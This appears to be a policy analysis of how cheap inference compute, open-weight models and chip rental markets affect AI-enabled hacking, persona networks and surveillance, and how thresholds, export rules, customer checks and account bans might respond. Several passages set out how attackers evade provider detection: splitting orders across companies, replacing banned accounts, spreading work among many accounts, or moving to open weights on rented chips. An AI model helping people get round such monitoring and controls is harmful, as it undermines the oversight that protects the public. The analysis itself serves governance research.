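OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes equations. V4 Pro on 10,000 half-used B200s would write about 77 billion tokens a day, so it could match that total in less than two days if its requests were as short as those in the test. Agents with long histories would take longer. OpenAI used a much better model, so the same amount of text from V4 Pro would not be an equivalent search.

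### How far open-weight models trail

Someone who rents chips also needs a model to run on them. Unless they own or have stolen a closed model, they have to use an open-weight one, and no open-weight model would match the frontier models used in several of the earlier cases.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tests, which made them about as good as the best closed models of March or April. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs. So an open-weight model may now be able to do some of the work that Anthropic used Mythos Preview for, though no one has shown one doing it across a whole operating system.

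The gap also depends on the task, and AISI found it wider on long attacks than on short exercises. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared 11 open-weight and eight closed models on a general index of ability. At comparable scores, the cheapest open-weight model typically cost about a fifth as much per task as a closed model. But closed models were cheaper at some scores, and only closed models reached the highest scores.

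Having plenty of chips would not close this gap directly. More tokens help most on tasks that the model can already do some of the time, as the experiments with repeated attempts showed.

### Token prices are falling anyway

Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell sharply during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the fall comes from customers choosing less capable models, so it doesn't show how quickly the price of a given quality of work is falling.

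Two narrower comparisons hold quality roughly fixed. The first runs the same model, R1, on two different chips. A B200 processes about seven times as many tokens as an H100 and costs $6.62 an hour instead of $2.80, so the cost of a million tokens falls from about $1.05 to $0.35. The second compares two models on the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest network attack for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra.

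Neither comparison gives an annual rate, but both suggest that ordinary progress can cut costs as much as a 58% fall in rents would. A glut might therefore bring forward savings that would have come anyway with the next chip or model.

A glut would also affect most people through token prices, because they buy tokens rather than rent chips. In Fort's price list, GPT-OSS-120b cost $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.19 per million written, or about 6 cents per million if it reads eight tokens for each one it writes. Running the same model on a rented H100 at $2.80 an hour costs about 17 cents per million if the chip is in use half the time, and 9 cents if it is always busy. A company that sells tokens can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers, while someone who rents chips for a single project has to pay for the idle time.

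But a seller of tokens can see the requests and refuse them, while someone who runs a model on rented chips has more privacy. A glut of chips would make this more private option cheaper.

### Which jobs cheaper chips would change

Whether a glut matters depends mainly on how much the job already costs. The table applies the 58% fall to the computing costs given in earlier sections. It assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving, which Anthropic or OpenAI would not have to do for their own models.

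| Job | Computing cost now | After a 58% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a kernel with a small model | under $100 | under $42 |
| Text for 10,000 personas, one month | $2,000 | $840 |
| Anthropic's search of OpenBSD | $20,000 | $8,400 |
| Reading a country's public posts with a small model | $3.7 million | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, at public prices | $6.5 million | $2.7 million |

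One server with eight H100s costs about $540 a day and, if it were always busy, could run about 12 kernel scans a day with GPT-OSS-120b. It could also write for far more than 10,000 personas. Saving another $58 per scan would not lead many more people to scan kernels, because almost anyone who wants to scan one can already afford the $100 it costs.

Cheaper chips also save little where computing is a small part of the cost. For the persona network with the small model, a 58% fall in the price of generating text would save about 2.5% of the total. For the WordPress flaws, where checking cost more than computing, the same fall would cut the combined cost by 17 to 26%.

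The effect is larger for jobs whose computing costs between $10,000 and several million dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of groups able to spend a given sum on a project is inversely proportional to that sum. If the price falls by 58%, about 2.4 times as many groups can afford the project. A company or a successful criminal gang can already afford a $20,000 search, and at $8,400 a small research group or a less successful gang might be able to afford it too. At $1.6 million, more governments and some private firms could afford to read a whole country's posts.

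Using a better model can add more to the cost than a glut would save. The $3.7 million estimate for reading a country assumes a very small model, which may miss too much. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists a much larger open-weight model at $0.30 per million tokens read. At that price, the job would cost about $10 million. A 58% fall in price would reduce that to $4.3 million, which is still more than the small model costs now.

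### Who would rent the chips

Attackers would not be the only ones to benefit from cheap chips. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the attacker had an 87% chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed. If cheap chips let both sides search twice, and all the searches are independent, the defender finds 99% of the flaws and the attacker's chance of finding each one rises to 36%. The attacker's chance of having at least one that the defender missed falls to

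1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.36)^100 = 30%.

The defender gains more because a second search finds most of the few flaws still left. But someone has to pay for the defender's searches and make the repairs. Nobody does this for an abandoned plugin, and the attacker's chance of finding any given flaw rises from 20% to 36%.

Ordinary customers would also compete for the chips. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40% by spring 2026 because of demand for Claude and open-weight models and because AI companies had raised new money. SemiAnalysis's price history shows that no H100s were available without a longer contract from February to April.

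Demand rose even for old chips. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020. Ornn found that the share of listed A100s that customers had rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September, while the number on offer grew by 13% and the price by 20%. Ornn doesn't claim that open-weight models caused this, but it does show that they give old chips a use. Background agents and overnight jobs don't need the fastest chips, and an A100 in constant use can generate a million tokens with GPT-OSS-120b for about $0.12, less than half the cost on an H100.

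By late November there were signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some start-ups may have committed to more servers than they needed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, writes that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for recent Nvidia chips from $15.50 to about $11. New US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies also freed some capacity.

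One cloud executive quoted by Сизов estimated that about a gigawatt of computing might return to the market, too little in his view to cause a glut. Going by SemiAnalysis's figures, a gigawatt could power about 585,000 B200s, more than 58 times the 10,000 chips considered here. Yet rents had barely moved. If the market can absorb that much capacity without a lasting fall in price, 10,000 spare chips won't cause one.

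Phillips describes the same pattern for tokens. As tokens became cheaper, customers used many more of them, although their spending grew more slowly. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. The extra demand would limit how far a glut of chips could push down rents, but it would not keep attackers out of the market. A criminal who expects to earn $100,000 from a search that costs $20,000 can outbid a company that wants chips to summarise documents.

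Chip owners can also turn customers away. Сизов reports that companies selling inference cut ties with Chinese clients after the new US limits. A provider is likely to ask who wants 10,000 chips, since the order is worth more than $1 million a day and the buyer probably needs a contract. It has much less reason to ask about an order for eight chips for one day, which is enough for many of the cheaper jobs.

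## Rules on training compute and rules on running models

Most laws written for advanced AI apply to models based on how much computation went into training them, regardless of how many chips someone rents to run them.

### What a training threshold measures

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. By the 6ND formula, a model with about 110 billion parameters reaches this threshold when it trains on 15 trillion tokens. On GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations a second, that takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or $19 million at $2.80 an hour. A US executive order, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a California law combines the same threshold with a test of the developer's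 revenue.

A threshold like this is easy to apply, because the developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. It also creates no extra work for most developers. But it relies on the assumptions that ability rises fairly predictably with training compute, that worrying abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and that a model's abilities are fixed once training ends.

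DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known exception. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 reasons at length before it answers, but it learned to do so through reinforcement learning, so inference alone doesn't explain the result. Developers can also stay under the threshold by using distillation. The further training on 800,000 examples in the earlier calculation took about one eight-thousandth of the threshold.

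The EU threshold also leaves a gap before release. Computation used to generate training data counts towards the total, but according to Ord, the Act requires oversight only when the developer puts the model on the EU market. Until then, a company can run thousands of copies of the model internally, as OpenAI did with an unreleased model for the Navier–Stokes proof. Ord suggests making companies disclose what their current systems can do, and mentions rules for whole companies instead of individual models.

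### Ord's rule of thumb

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gives a rough formula for comparing a model that uses a lot of inference with one that has had more pretraining. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If someone multiplies a model's usual inference by m, then

effective training compute = actual training compute × m^0.7.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU line, is given 10,000 times its usual inference, it should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The extra inference is four factors of ten, and each is worth 0.7 of a factor of ten in training compute, which raises the training equivalent from 10²⁴ to 10^26.8. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷, a hundred times the EU line.

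Reaching the line itself takes much less. The exponent of 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1, and the table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Exponent | Extra inference to lift a 10²⁴ model to 10²⁵ | To lift it to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

The formula works only while extra inference keeps helping. Many methods eventually plateau, and Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the inference. Developers have since raised these plateaus, but an old model can stall early, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. The formula also depends on what counts as the usual amount of inference, which for a coding agent is already millions of tokens.

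Models above the training-compute threshold benefit from extra inference too. If everyone uses 27 times as much inference, the ranking of models may hardly change, but the threshold no longer marks the same level of danger. Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training.

### Who can afford the extra inference

Stolen or open weights are worth less for large-scale use if the model needs a lot of inference on every task, because they save only the cost of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year.

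Suppose a model just below the EU line needs 27 times its usual inference to do a job well. Reading the public posts of a whole country would then cost $100 million instead of $3.7 million, enough to put off some governments. But a single dangerous task that normally costs $10, such as finding out how to get past an obstacle in making a weapon, would cost only $270, or $7,200 at 720 times the usual inference. Heavy inference therefore makes more models dangerous when someone has only a few such tasks, provided the models can do them with enough inference.

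### Changing the threshold or testing at several budgets

If regulators counted inference towards the threshold by simply adding its operations to those used in training, almost nothing would change. Running a model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has to process 45 trillion before its inference compute equals its training compute. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote about Navier–Stokes are 0.3% of that. Caparelli Piochi warns that agents' total inference can far exceed the training budget, but this is plausible only over many tasks.

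Using Ord's formula instead of simple addition would make the result depend on how each customer runs the model. He writes that the present thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A developer can't know at release how much inference each customer will use. He also considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose further training lets them benefit from long reasoning. That would catch more of the right models, but it would be harder to tell which models it applies to.

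A better option is to measure a model's abilities directly. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. Ord says the California law doesn't allow this. The EU's code of practice for developers already requires them to take inference compute into account.

Caparelli Piochi proposes making this more specific by having developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. The budget can make a large difference to the results. AISI's estimate of the length of hacking task a model can complete grew sevenfold when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

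Such tests are cheap for a large developer. At AISI's prices, ten attacks of 100 million tokens each cost about $850 in total with Claude Opus 4.6. The same runs also show what the model had achieved after 1 million and 10 million tokens, so testing at several budgets need not cost much more than testing only at the highest.

The declared budget should cover more than one request, though, because a harness can link a hundred requests of a million tokens each into one long attack, or send them all at once as separate attempts. For an open-weight model, the developer can publish the budgets it tested but can't stop anyone from using more. Regulators can learn from a declaration what a model can do, but the declaration doesn't limit anyone's use of the model.

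Caparelli Piochi also wants providers to keep the model's full written reasoning in high-risk uses, so that auditors can inspect it. This would help investigations only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and it doesn't always. Keeping the reasoning also reduces users' privacy, because it often repeats what they have told the model.

### The US rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, US export controls limited who could buy advanced chips but mostly did not limit who could rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a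 Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips. The subsidiary could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in third countries. Before the rule took effect, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill giving BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, according to the technology site Gear Live.

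Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a data centre may provide such customers with up to 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that already served such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

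This limit affects training much more than it affects running models. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on 760 H100s would take about five months, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take just over a year. But if those chips ran GPT-OSS-120b for half the day, they could process about 295 billion tokens, enough for nearly 600 scans of the FreeBSD kernel or almost 5 million personas. The chips would cost about $51,000 a day.

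A customer could also rent several smaller blocks from unconnected data centres. This works poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange corrections, but the separation hardly matters for inference. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move their training home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what the customer does with the chips. It doesn't affect a criminal gang in a country outside the group, or anyone who owns the chips they use. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. The gap doesn't measure smuggling, because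 the two sides count goods that pass through other countries differently and many servers contain no AI chips. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Some of the burden falls on companies with no Chinese customers. Anyone selling advanced chips to buyers in Brazil, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia now needs a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure overstates the harm to legitimate users, because it includes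 some business the rule was meant to stop. The harm to individuals' privacy is small, because a data centre has to find out who owns its customers but doesn't have to look at their data.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A broader approach is to make cloud companies identify all their large customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Some export licences contain a similar condition. A US rule published in January 2026 allows certain chips to be exported to China but requires the buyer to screen customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

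A cloud company can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It can also measure traffic between machines without reading it, and a large training run produces a lot of that traffic. Thousands of separate model copies produce little, so they may look like a popular service run by any other business. The company would have to inspect the work itself to find out whether the copies are scanning code for a defender or an attacker, and that would expose trade secrets and personal data.

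The order size at which customer checks begin determines whom they can catch. If they start at 1,000 chips, someone who needs 10,000 can avoid them by placing eleven orders of just over 900 with different companies. If they start at eight chips, they cover someone who wants to scan a dozen kernels in a day, but also many students, small firms and university groups. Criminals can get around the checks by using a front company, and honest customers without the right papers lose access. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls all to become less effective as more companies can supply inference.

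Customer checks are therefore most useful for jobs that need many chips for weeks. They could also help after a crime, if investigators can trace an attack to a rented server and the cloud company knows who rented it. The company doesn't need to inspect what customers run for either use.

### Detecting and banning accounts

Companies that sell access to their own models can see much more, including the prompts, the replies and often the results of commands an agent has run. This let Anthropic recognise an espionage campaign that a chip supplier would have seen only as ordinary computing. The company can also stop such a campaign the same day, while a new law might take years.

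But an attacker can open another account. Bans can be thought of as a charge on each token:

added cost per token = price of a new account ÷ tokens used before a ban.

If an account costs $2 and lasts for 10 million tokens before it is banned, bans add 20 cents per million tokens to the attacker's costs. That is about a quarter of the 85 cents per million in AISI's estimate for a long attack with Claude Opus 4.6. To raise the total to ten times those 85 cents, the company would have to ban each account after about 260,000 tokens, which an honest programmer's agent can use in a morning. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $50, replacing banned accounts would add $5 per million tokens, even if each account still lasted for 10 million.

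Splitting the work among many accounts also makes each one look less suspicious, so companies have to search for links between them. The resellers in the distillation dispute had thousands of accounts. Attackers who move to an open-weight model on chips they own or rent avoid bans altogether, though they may have to accept a weaker model.

Detection requires the company's software, and sometimes its staff, to examine private conversations. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found surveillance records that a customer had uploaded, which shows how much a provider may see. Security researchers are especially likely to be banned by mistake, because their requests resemble those of attackers. Companies could reduce these mistakes by verifying researchers in advance, but large firms would probably pass such checks more easily than independent volunteers.

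### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, instead of trying to stop every attacker. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking tests, so defenders may have about half a year before attackers can run a similar model in private. They may have less time if the new model goes on sale sooner and its safeguards fail.

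Half a year is enough only if people can make the repairs in that time. Reviewing Cloudflare's scanner findings would take one person about two years, or four people six months, not counting the time to make and install fixes. Paying a maintainer may therefore help a volunteer project more than giving it free use of a model.

Giving defenders early access to a model has little effect on ordinary users' privacy, but it makes them wait for the model and lets the developer decide who counts as a defender. A small company left out of the programme still has the same security flaws and may later face better-equipped attackers. Early access also doesn't help against fake personas or surveillance, because there is no flaw to repair.

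### Which bottleneck each measure affects

A measure can help most when it limits access to something the operator lacks or supplies something the defender lacks. The table compares measures on this basis, including two from earlier sections that don't depend on AI models or chips.

| Measure | What it limits or supplies | Where that matters most | Where it matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold with tests at large budgets | Knowledge of a model's abilities before release | Exploits, long attacks, weapons | Tasks that weak models can do |
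| US remote-access rule | Large blocks of chips for Chinese companies | Training large models | Code scans, personas |
| Cloud customer checks | Anonymous use of many rented chips | Jobs lasting weeks on thousands of chips | Jobs for a few servers |
| Account bans | Access to closed models | Distillation, intrusions that need a strong model | Tasks that open-weight models can do |
| Early access, with paid repairs | Defenders' time and attention | Maintained software | Abandoned plugins and old servers |
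| Dearer social media accounts | Believable identities | Persona networks | Articles placed with real editors |
| Warrants for bought data | Access to personal records | Surveillance by agencies under the law | Public posts |

Chip controls would have prevented few of the cases here, because a lack of chips rarely limited the operators. The controls could still slow the training of the next open-weight model, which many later uses may depend on.

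### Regulating uses

The case for regulating uses is strongest when the same computation can do good or harm. A defender and an attacker may run the same scan of the same code, with the same model and number of tokens. Limiting chips or tokens affects both, while a law against breaking into computers affects only the attacker and still applies if the attacker switches to a smaller model or buys a server. A warrant requirement for bought data has the same advantage.

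Laws on how AI is used have weaknesses that more copies make worse. To enforce these laws, someone has to notice the harm, find out who caused it and be able to take legal action against them. One person can now run operations in dozens of countries, and it is harder to add investigators than instances. A government is also unlikely to enforce a rule strictly against its own intelligence service unless courts or legislators can see what the service does.

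Punishment after the event is also a poor response to a harm as grave as a biological attack. Someone planning an attack needs good answers to only a few questions, so they can use thousands of times the usual inference compute on each. If the model has open weights, its developer can't withdraw it once the danger becomes known. Regulators therefore need to see how well a model can help with such an attack when tested with very large amounts of inference compute, before the developer releases the weights. This applies even to models trained with well below 10²⁵ operations.
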